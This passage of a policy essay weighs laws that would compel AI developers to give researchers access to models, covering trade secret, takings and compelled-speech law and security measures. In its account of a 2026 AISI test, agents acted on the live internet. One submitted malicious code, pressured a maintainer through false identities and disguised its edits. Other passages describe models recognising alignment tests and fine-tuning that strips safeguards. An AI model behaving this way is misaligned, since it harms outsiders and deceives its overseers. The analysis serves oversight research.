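Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, showed the value of full trial reports in its 2014 review of Tamiflu, an influenza drug that governments had stockpiled at great expense. Its reviewers had pressed for the reports for years. The EMA released parts of them, and the manufacturer, Roche, eventually supplied the rest. The reviewers found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and that the trials gave no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers have defended the drug using data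 on patients already in hospital. Researchers could debate this publicly because the company and the regulator were no longer the only ones with the evidence.

Under Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes clinical reports without waiting for a request. Companies propose redactions of commercially confidential information and must justify each one, but the agency decides what to redact. Companies must also protect patients' identities. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in 2023.

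People can also request documents under the EU's general law on access to official records, and companies have challenged releases under that law. PTC Therapeutics tried to block the release of a report on its muscular dystrophy drug Translarna, and MSD Animal Health and Intervet tried to block the release of toxicology studies of a flea and tick treatment for dogs. The companies argued that the EMA should presume such reports confidential as a whole.

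The Court of Justice rejected both challenges on 22 January 2020. It held that the EMA did not have to apply a general presumption of confidentiality. A company that wants to withhold a passage must explain specifically how releasing it would harm commercial interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical. Like the DSA's rule that a platform must substantiate the vulnerability it claims, this requires the party that knows most about the information to justify keeping it secret.

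Drug regulation is a better precedent for compelling disclosure of safety evidence than for compelling access to models. The EMA already holds the trial reports, so a request requires the company to do some redacting but no laboratory work. A competitor cannot make the drug from a trial report, and the agency generally treats manufacturing details as confidential. The closest equivalent to a trial report in AI is a developer's full record of its safety tests, while a model's weights are more like the means of making the drug.

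## The trade secret and property objection

A drug company that has to publish its trial reports often still has a patent that stops rivals from copying the medicine. An AI developer usually has no comparable protection for a model's weights. Copyright probably does not cover them, so the developer relies on keeping them secret.

Copyright exceptions mostly concern works that the owner has already released. If a university copies a publisher's articles too freely, the publisher can sue for damages and keep selling them. But once a rival has a developer's weights or training methods, a court can punish whoever leaked them and still cannot undo the disclosure. Damages may not help much either, because few researchers or universities could pay what a leading model is worth.

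Secrets can also leak when researchers are honest. A researcher who spends months inside a company may learn which training methods failed, and she may later be offered a job by a competitor that could save a great deal of money with that knowledge. She learns much less of commercial value if she only sends prompts or runs approved analyses on the company's servers, so the objection is strongest against giving her a copy of the weights or the details of training.

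### Unpublished works in copyright

Copyright law also gives weight to an owner's decision to withhold a work. The leading American case is *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). The publisher Harper & Row had sold *Time* magazine the right to print excerpts from former President Gerald Ford's memoirs before the book came out. *The Nation*, a political magazine, obtained the manuscript and ran an article first, quoting at least 300 words from it. *Time* then cancelled its excerpts and refused to pay the remaining $12,500.

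The Supreme Court rejected *The Nation*'s fair use defence, even though the quotations were a tiny part of the book and concerned Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon, a subject of great public interest. The Court said an author's right to control the first public appearance of a work ordinarily outweighs a claim of fair use.

A developer that has never released its weights could rely on the same principle, if copyright covered them. But Congress amended the fair use statute in 1992 to clarify that a work can qualify for fair use even if it is unpublished. *The Nation* also caused harm by publishing the passages, whereas a researcher who studies a model on the developer's own machines leaves the developer free to decide whether to release it. *Harper & Row* is therefore a good argument against publishing the weights, but a weaker one against studying them in private.

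### What trade secret law forbids and allows

Trade secret law forbids only certain ways of acquiring, using and disclosing a secret, so a company's control over the information depends on how other people obtain it.

Article 3 of the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive lists lawful ways to acquire a trade secret, including independent discovery and observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in one's possession. The directive's preamble says a contract can forbid reverse engineering unless another law limits such contracts, so a developer's terms of service may restrict researchers here too.

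Article 3 also makes it lawful to acquire, use or disclose a trade secret to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1 preserves rules that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities. A statute on research access would therefore be compatible with the directive, and a researcher who complied with the statute would not break trade secret law.

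Article 5 protects some people whom no such statute covers. A court must dismiss a company's claim if the defendant was exercising freedom of expression, or was revealing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A researcher who found that a company had concealed a failed safety test would have a good case. Her case would be less certain if she had found a dangerous flaw unknown to the company, because such a flaw is not obviously misconduct.

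In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court when someone acquires a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy, or discloses it in breach of such a duty. Under the act, reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means. Its protection for disclosure in the public interest is narrower than Europe's, covering only people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer, or in a court document filed under seal. This would not cover a researcher who publishes a paper about a model that deceives its testers, because the paper is not a confidential report and the deception may not violate any law.

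The American act also limits what a company can do about a researcher who changes jobs. A judge may not use it to stop her from joining a rival, and may restrict her work there only on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what she knows. This protects workers, but it also gives developers a reason to worry about which researchers they give access to.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

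A US legislature can change trade secret statutes, but the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule.

Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides. Congress changed the disclosure rules twice, and the Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

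| Data submitted | Disclosure rule at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | The statute was silent | No. Nobody had promised secrecy, and pesticides had long been a matter of public concern |
| 1972 to 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes. Disclosure would break an explicit assurance |
| After 1978 | The EPA could disclose all health, safety and environmental data | No. Monsanto knew the condition and accepted it in return for the right to sell |

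The 1978 rules still protected manufacturing and quality-control processes, much as the European Medicines Agency generally keeps a drug's manufacturing details confidential when it publishes trial reports.

#### What the company gets in return

The Court in *Monsanto* required the conditions to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest and treated registration as a valuable benefit that Monsanto could decline by selling only abroad. Later cases have depended on whether the owner actually received something in exchange.

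Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 requiring tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it thought publication might reduce health risks. A federal law already required the companies to report ingredients, but in confidence and without linking them to particular brands. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston held that the Massachusetts law took the companies' property without compensation. The judges in the majority gave different reasons. The lead opinion stressed that publication would destroy the value of the recipes, and did not accept that permission to keep selling a lawful product was a benefit like Monsanto's registration.

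*Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023) involved much less valuable property. Valancourt is a small publisher that prints neglected old fiction on demand. US law requires publishers to deposit two copies of each new work for the Library of Congress, and in 2018 the Copyright Office demanded copies of more than 300 Valancourt books under threat of fines. The government argued that the deposit was part of the exchange for copyright protection. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument because copyright now arises automatically, so a publisher gains nothing by depositing its books.

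The decision concerned physical books, which courts protect more strictly than information. Its reasoning still suggests that a legislature should offer developers a real benefit in return for access, such as a licence to release a model or protection from some kinds of liability. White's proposal follows this approach, since companies that refuse access would lose the data-mining exceptions.

#### Drug prices in Oregon

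The most recent appeals court decision is more favourable to disclosure. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report costs, profits and the reasons for certain large price increases. The state publishes the reports but may publish trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. By the end of 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had released none of them.

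The trade association PhRMA argued that every such release would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that claim in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Lucy Koh, writing for the majority, weighed the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic loss and the character of the government's action. She reasoned that drug companies have long been heavily regulated and know Oregon's rule when they choose to sell there. Expectations of secrecy may be especially low for health and safety information. The state might release only part of a secret and leave most of its value intact.

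Koh acknowledged that *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gave some support to the opposite view. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a fair exchange for handing over 47% of the crop. She distinguished the case because it concerned the physical seizure of goods, and because the Supreme Court had set it apart from laws that require safety information about hazardous products.

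*Stolfi* offers only limited support for an AI law. PhRMA challenged the rule as a whole, so it had to show that every possible release would be a taking. Koh accepted that publishing a single valuable figure might completely destroy a secret, and a company could still sue over such a release. Her reasoning also relied on a history of drug regulation dating back to 1906, and AI has no such history.

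In *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the Supreme Court has been asked to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). xAI urged the Court to take the case, warning that the Ninth Circuit's approach would put training data at risk along with Coca-Cola's formula (*Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). On 22 June 2026 the justices invited the federal government's views on whether to hear it (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

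For now, a US access law would be safest if it concerned safety, applied only to models released after it passed, gave developers something in exchange and kept their secrets confidential. Where researchers work also matters. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. University researchers with a legal right to desks in a developer's office might look more like the organisers than inspectors. Remote access avoids that comparison, unless a court decides that using a company's servers is also a form of entry.

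### xAI's challenge in California

The property argument has already reached the courts in an AI case. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources and size and whether it contains personal information. Unlike SB 53, the law has no provision that lets developers redact trade secrets.

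xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets, forced it to speak and was too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes why the property claim failed at that stage. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It admitted that many companies' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

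OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without suing. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks xAI would probably have to show why its summary would reveal more than theirs. He adds, in xAI's favour, that the law covers models released since 2022, so some developers collected their data before they could have known they would have to describe it.

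Bernal's ruling suggests that a developer opposing research access would have to identify the secret that a particular experiment would expose. The developer could do this easily if researchers asked to copy the weights, but would find it much harder if they asked to run extra prompts.

#### The compelled-speech argument

xAI's other main argument is that the First Amendment protects a right to stay silent. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say, which means that the state needs a compelling reason and a closely tailored rule. They apply easier tests to commercial speech. xAI wants that category limited to speech that proposes a transaction, such as advertising, and argues that a company keeping quiet about its training methods is not advertising anything.

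Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products. He applied an intermediate test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The duty to publish remains in force, and the proceedings before Bernal are on hold. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

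The question is fair, since consumers might like to know almost anything about a company. But if courts accepted xAI's answer, applied strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief supporting California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products.

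Compelled access may avoid much of this dispute, because a developer that lets a researcher run tests does not have to make any statement. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The paper addresses restrictions on releasing models, so its conclusion supports compelled access only by analogy. Requiring a developer to explain in writing how a model was trained would be much closer to compelled speech than requiring it to permit an experiment.

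### A court that sees the secret

European law offers a way to handle companies that say they cannot explain a decision without revealing a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk in an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitled her to meaningful information about the logic of the decision, but Dun & Bradstreet, citing its trade secrets, refused to give her more than limited information.

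The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access when a trade secret was at stake.

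The judgment shows that a company can argue for secrecy before a neutral body without first losing the secret, and that the company cannot decide the matter alone. It does not help safety researchers directly, because it concerns people's rights over decisions about themselves. The procedure works well when the dispute is about a few pages of explanation, but a regulator would need more technical help to judge whether a set of activations could reveal how a model was trained.

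### Confidential access, payment and control over findings

The main reply to the trade secret objection is that a company can give researchers confidential access without losing its property in the secret. The Supreme Court wrote in *Monsanto* that a company loses that property by disclosing the secret to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information". Companies routinely share secrets with employees and contractors, who do have such an obligation. A statute could place researchers under the same duty, penalize them for breaking it, and temporarily bar them from working on similar projects for a competitor. Because that bar would limit researchers' freedom, it should apply only to those who see commercially valuable methods.

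These rules reduce the risk but cannot remove it, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of people who know the secret. The objection therefore still supports limiting access to what the research needs.

Compensation can cover some of the remaining loss. In *Monsanto* the Court would not block disclosure even of data submitted under a promise of secrecy, because the company could seek compensation from the government afterwards. The pesticide statute could also require a company to compensate a rival if the EPA used the rival's data to assess the company's product. If the two could not agree on an amount, an arbitrator would set it.

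American courts generally measure compensation by the owner's loss rather than the public's gain. If a secret stays confidential, the loss from remote access would mainly be staff time and computing, which a fee could cover. Public money or a levy on developers would be a better source for that fee than researchers' own budgets, since otherwise only rich universities could afford to apply. Compensation is a poor remedy for leaked weights, because the owner's loss could be far larger than any research programme could pay.

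Developers could also review findings before publication and ask researchers to remove trade secrets. However, a company could use this power to delay or suppress results it dislikes. In 1995 Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, withdrew a paper that a leading medical journal had accepted. She had found that cheaper thyroid drugs were equivalent to Synthroid. Synthroid's manufacturer had paid for the study under a contract that required its written consent to publication. The paper did not appear until 1997.

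Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report raise a similar difficulty because outsiders cannot check whether the company was hiding bad news, though there is no evidence that it was.

A statute could make suppression harder by giving the developer a short deadline and requiring it to name the secret in each passage it wants removed. If the researcher disagreed, a regulator or court would read the passage and decide, as in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The developer would have no power over her conclusions, and she could always disclose that a passage had been redacted.

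Some cases would remain difficult because a researcher could not fully explain her finding without revealing a trade secret. Suppose she discovers that a valuable, secret training method makes models more likely to deceive their users. A regulator could let her publish the result without describing the method, but then other scientists could not check her work, and other developers might go on using the method without knowing the risk. If the danger were serious enough, the regulator should be able to order disclosure and compensate the developer for the loss.

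## The security and misuse objection

Compensation can cover some of the money a developer loses when a trade secret leaks, but a dangerous model leaking or an experiment going wrong may harm people who have nothing to do with the company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), who support outside testing, warn in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* that an "ill-formed" legal duty could significantly compromise the security of models.

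The objection combines four risks. A thief could steal the model's weights through a research partner, a competitor could copy its abilities by training on its answers, an approved researcher could misuse it, and the testing itself could harm outsiders. A precaution against one risk may not protect against another.

### Theft through a research partner

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known study of weight theft. It describes 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. It also defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. The first should keep out amateurs, and the fifth should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND thought no company could reach the fifth level at the time.

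RAND advised developers to keep model weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access them, and strengthen the interfaces through which people use the model. Compelled access would work against this advice by adding people and connections. It would add copies of the weights only if the law required the developer to hand them over.

Some developers have since tightened their security. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard with more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The company did not claim that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders. A spy on a university team would therefore be a real threat, as would one on the developer's own staff.

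Two known leaks happened without a break-in, after developers gave partners copies of their models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. There is no public case of someone stealing a leading model's weights through a researcher's remote access, but few researchers have had such access, and a company might not notice or announce a theft.

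Remote access has weak points of its own. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and listed threats including model theft, stolen login details, accidental exposure, and access that continues after a project ends. They recommend familiar precautions, such as giving people only the access they need and setting an end date. Google supported the work, and staff of leading AI companies took part, so developers' concerns were well represented. The report still calls outside evaluation essential and says that developers restrict it because the risks are poorly understood.

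### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can imitate a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Hurel and colleagues list this kind of threat separately as "capability reconstruction".

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in July talks with the United States, had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with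 American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

This dispute affects how much harm a leak of research data could do, but it has little bearing on ordinary black-box access. A company can distil a model through customer accounts, so it has little reason to infiltrate a university. A researcher with a named login and an agreed project would also find it harder to collect answers in bulk unnoticed than someone with hundreds of false accounts.

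The risk grows when researchers receive outputs that customers do not. A model's full written reasoning is valuable training material, and many developers show customers only a summary. Researchers may also want the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which saves them from asking the same question many times. Bucknall and colleagues support giving evaluators these probabilities but acknowledge that the probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used such information to recover the final layer, a small part of the model, from two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI changed its interface in response.

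*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists watermarks and model "fingerprints" among the defences against distillation. These may help a developer show later where a copy came from, but they do not prevent copying. A cap on the outputs a researcher may take away would do more. The experiments with auditing agents suggest that a low cap on queries would make much of the research impossible, so it would be better to let researchers run many queries on the developer's servers and limit what they can take away.

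### Misuse by an approved researcher

The usual cautionary example about academic access is Cambridge Analytica. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 300,000 people took the quiz, but Facebook at the time also let apps collect information about users' friends, so the data covered up to 87 million people. Kogan's private company broke Facebook's rules by passing data to an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm.

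Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 and asked those involved to confirm that they had deleted the data. In 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy practices, including the access it had given to apps.

The case shows that an academic post is poor evidence of how someone will use data. The case is weaker evidence against a vetted programme, because Kogan used an interface open to app developers generally and collected the data through a company. No regulator had examined his project, funding or security. Facebook relied on a promise after the data had left its servers and could not check whether anyone had kept a copy.

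Companies can also use the scandal as an excuse. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and cited its privacy agreement with the FTC. A senior FTC official replied that the agreement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. This is another reason not to leave vetting to developers.

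The obvious danger is that a researcher could use an AI model without safeguards to plan an attack. Testers often need such a version to measure what a model can do. If they can fine-tune a model, they may be able to remove the safeguards themselves. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of an OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20.

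That result supports strict supervision of fine-tuning, but it also shows that paying customers had the same opportunity. Gomes argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes people towards models and providers that nobody monitors. His evidence comes mainly from chip smuggling and the spread of downloadable models, so it applies to AI access only by analogy. A malicious researcher who could use an open model might not bother with vetting and recorded logins. The exception is a proprietary model with a dangerous ability that no open model yet has, which is also the kind safety researchers most need to examine.

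Honest researchers can create a related danger by publishing a method for defeating safeguards. Coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, partly addresses this danger. The researcher tells the company first and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works less well if the company cannot fix the flaw in time, or if the method also works on open models, because developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

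### Harm caused by the test itself

In July 2026 a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led an AI model to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

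In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent left messages and account details that later agents found and used.

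The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI acknowledged that the outcome in several cases had depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led them to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had the right instructions.

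#### The October investigations

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The AISI team took the running summary of past actions that the model was working from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly whether the attack was acceptable.

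After about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 attempts.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran 100 simulated scenarios with eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models tried in 8% or fewer, and two never did. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the team could not say whether they would behave as well outside a test. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret because it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

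These results mean that testers cannot rely on instructions, or on a model's own account of what is right, to keep an agent within bounds. They also show the value of deep access. The team had the models' full written reasoning and considered it crucial to understanding the incident. A small group at each organisation read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group read versions without the sensitive details.

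At least one tester besides AISI has lost control of an experiment. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, meant to isolate its exercise from the internet but misconfigured it. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise traces the three incidents it disclosed in July to a misconfigured environment at an outside tester.

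Opponents of compelled access can fairly say that if a government institute and a specialist company make such mistakes, a university laboratory probably will too. But developers have had similar failures, including the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face. The danger came from letting capable agents act on the internet with their safeguards off. A researcher who reads a model's activations while it answers fixed questions does not need to give the model internet access or tools. The precautions should therefore depend on the experiment. A law that treated all white-box research as more dangerous than all black-box testing would sometimes rank the safer experiment as the more dangerous one.

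AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, added monitoring that can detect misconduct during a run, and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

### Export controls and foreign researchers

Security law can also limit who a developer may allow to use its models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

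American export rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of the most powerful proprietary models, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. The action against Anthropic shows that the government can still restrict a model at short notice, even one that customers use only as an online service.

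A duty to admit foreign researchers could therefore subject a developer to conflicting legal obligations. If a European regulator ordered an American company to let a team in Amsterdam study a model's activations, and the Commerce Department refused permission, the company would have to break either European or American law. The problem could also arise within the United States, since many university research groups include foreign nationals.

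A statute could suspend the duty while an export licence was pending and require the developer to apply for one promptly. It could also let a researcher with permission run the experiment for a colleague without it, as long as export rules allowed the colleague to see the results. Neither provision would give a foreign researcher access if the American government firmly opposed it. Governments might have to agree in advance on which institutions qualify.

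### Rooms and servers that keep the model in place

The simplest technical precaution is remote white-box access, either in a guarded room or through a server that the developer or a regulator controls. A reviewer or an automatic check examines the results before the researcher may take them away, and the system records her actions. Copyright officials set a similar limit on text mining when they allowed remote access to collections but not copies.

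Statistical agencies have long given researchers controlled access to confidential data. At Britain's Office for National Statistics, accredited researchers analyse confidential records in a secure environment, and staff check their results before release. A file of a model's activations is harder to check than a table of averages, because certain combinations of activations can help someone reconstruct the model's weights.

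A limit on outgoing data helps because weights are so large. At 100 megabytes a day, removing a full copy of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take more than 27 years. The same allowance would still be enough for many charts, statistics and short text results, though a researcher who needed raw activations from millions of prompts would have to analyse them on the server.

Remote services for interpretability already exist for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, received $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. A researcher specifies which activations to read or change, and her software turns the request into a list of operations. The service runs them on a model it has already loaded and returns the requested values. Many people can share one copy of a large model, so a small laboratory does not need its own expensive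 chips.

The service shows that remote white-box research is practical, but not that remote access protects secrets, because anyone can download the models it hosts. A developer could adapt the service by permitting only certain operations and limiting the size of the results. These restrictions would probably suit routine experiments better than new ones, since an original method might need an operation that the developer had not permitted.

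A researcher working on someone else's server also needs to know whether they are studying the right model. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, funded by the Chinese company Huawei and overseen by British officials, inspected the source code of Huawei's network equipment. Its staff struggled for years to confirm that the code they examined matched the software running in British networks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an AI developer could similarly submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design. An outsider would still need a way to verify that the developer used the identifiers honestly.

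### Secure enclaves

On an ordinary server, whoever runs the machine can see everything on it. A secure enclave is a part of the hardware that encrypts a computation and hides it from the machine's operator. A test inside one could work as follows:

1. The developer and the researcher agree on a program that will load the model, ask the test questions and calculate a score.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed digital fingerprint of it, using a key built into the chip.
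3. Both sides check the fingerprint, so each knows that the agreed program is running.
4. The developer sends encrypted weights and the researcher sends encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs, and the enclave releases the score and nothing else.

In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that the protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. They tested single chips, whereas a leading model runs on many chips that must exchange data securely.

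Bucknall and colleagues describe a 2024 trial of the idea by Trask and colleagues. The trial kept the weights from the evaluator, but it could run only standard test questions, and it revealed the model's architecture. Interpretability research would be harder to do in an enclave because researchers often choose each step after seeing the last result. Each change to the program would need a new agreement, unless the developer approved a flexible set of tools at the start.

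Enclaves also depend on the physical security of the machine. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat the protections of several leading designs. Chip makers generally do not promise that their products will withstand such attacks. Whether the developer or the researcher hosts the enclave, the other has to trust the host not to tamper with the hardware, so a neutral data centre would be safer for both.

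### Hiding the test from the developer

Researchers also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees them, it can train the next model on them, and the score will no longer measure what the researcher intended. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars recognised the official test from details such as the position of the steering wheel and ran more cleanly during it.

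They define the difficulty with sets. Let *P* be the information a party wants to keep private and *R* the information it needs from the other side. A mutual privacy problem exists when the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide and the developer also needs something the evaluator wants to hide:

*P*(developer) ∩ *R*(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and *P*(evaluator) ∩ *R*(developer) ≠ ∅

An evaluator may need activations that the developer considers secret, and the developer may want to watch the test to make sure the evaluator stays within the agreed limits.

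Most proposals protect only the developer. In one, the developer reads and approves every line of the researcher's code. Others use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, but these proposals assume that the developer can see the whole test. Current practice has the same weakness. Some developers promise not to keep evaluators' questions, but evaluators cannot reliably check whether they do.

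In principle, cryptography could hide both the model and the questions without special hardware, by splitting the calculation between computers so that none of them has access to all the data, but this method is far too slow for a leading model. In 2023 a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token, a word or part of a word, from a model with only seven billion parameters.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a trusted intermediary that sees both sides' information and tells each only what it needs to know. This requires no technical advance, but the developer would have to give up some control. A regulator could fill the role under a law on compelled access if its own security was good enough. Otherwise, thieves would have one more place to steal the weights from.

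Hiding the test from the developer also makes misuse harder to prevent. A developer that cannot see a researcher's questions cannot tell if she starts asking for help with a weapon. The intermediary could monitor her instead, or an automatic monitor inside an enclave could stop a suspicious test without showing the developer its contents. Such a monitor would produce false alarms, because genuine safety tests often involve dangerous requests.

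### What each protection can do

The ratings below are rough judgements from the evidence above, since nobody has tested all these protections on a leading proprietary model.

| Protection | Theft of weights | Copying from answers | Misuse by a researcher | Harm from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded room or controlled server | Large reduction | Moderate, if it limits outgoing data | Moderate, through logs and review | Small, unless it also blocks internet access |
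| Secure enclave | Large reduction, if nobody tampers with the hardware | Large, if only a score comes out | Moderate, because only the agreed program runs | Small, unless it also blocks internet access |
| Hiding the test from the developer | None by itself | Could increase the risk | Could increase the risk | Could increase the risk |
| Isolation from the internet and live monitoring | Moderate | Small | Moderate | Large reduction |

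Theft is the easiest of the four risks to reduce, because most research does not require giving anyone a copy of the weights. Misuse by an approved researcher is the hardest, because she may need to see dangerous outputs to do her work. Vetting and penalties can make misuse less likely, but a secure server or enclave cannot stop her from using what she remembers. For the few experiments that could reveal how to cause mass casualties, a regulator might reasonably admit only researchers with government security clearance, even though this would exclude many capable scientists.

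## The tests applied to three requests for access

Imagine six researchers at a public university who want to know whether a company's chatbot behaves better when it recognises a test. A government grant pays for their work, and no AI company funds them. The company sells the chatbot as an online service and has never released the weights. The team makes three requests:

- **Request A** is to test the public service, including with prompts meant to defeat its safeguards, without being banned.
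- **Request B** is to study and alter the model's internals through remote white-box access.
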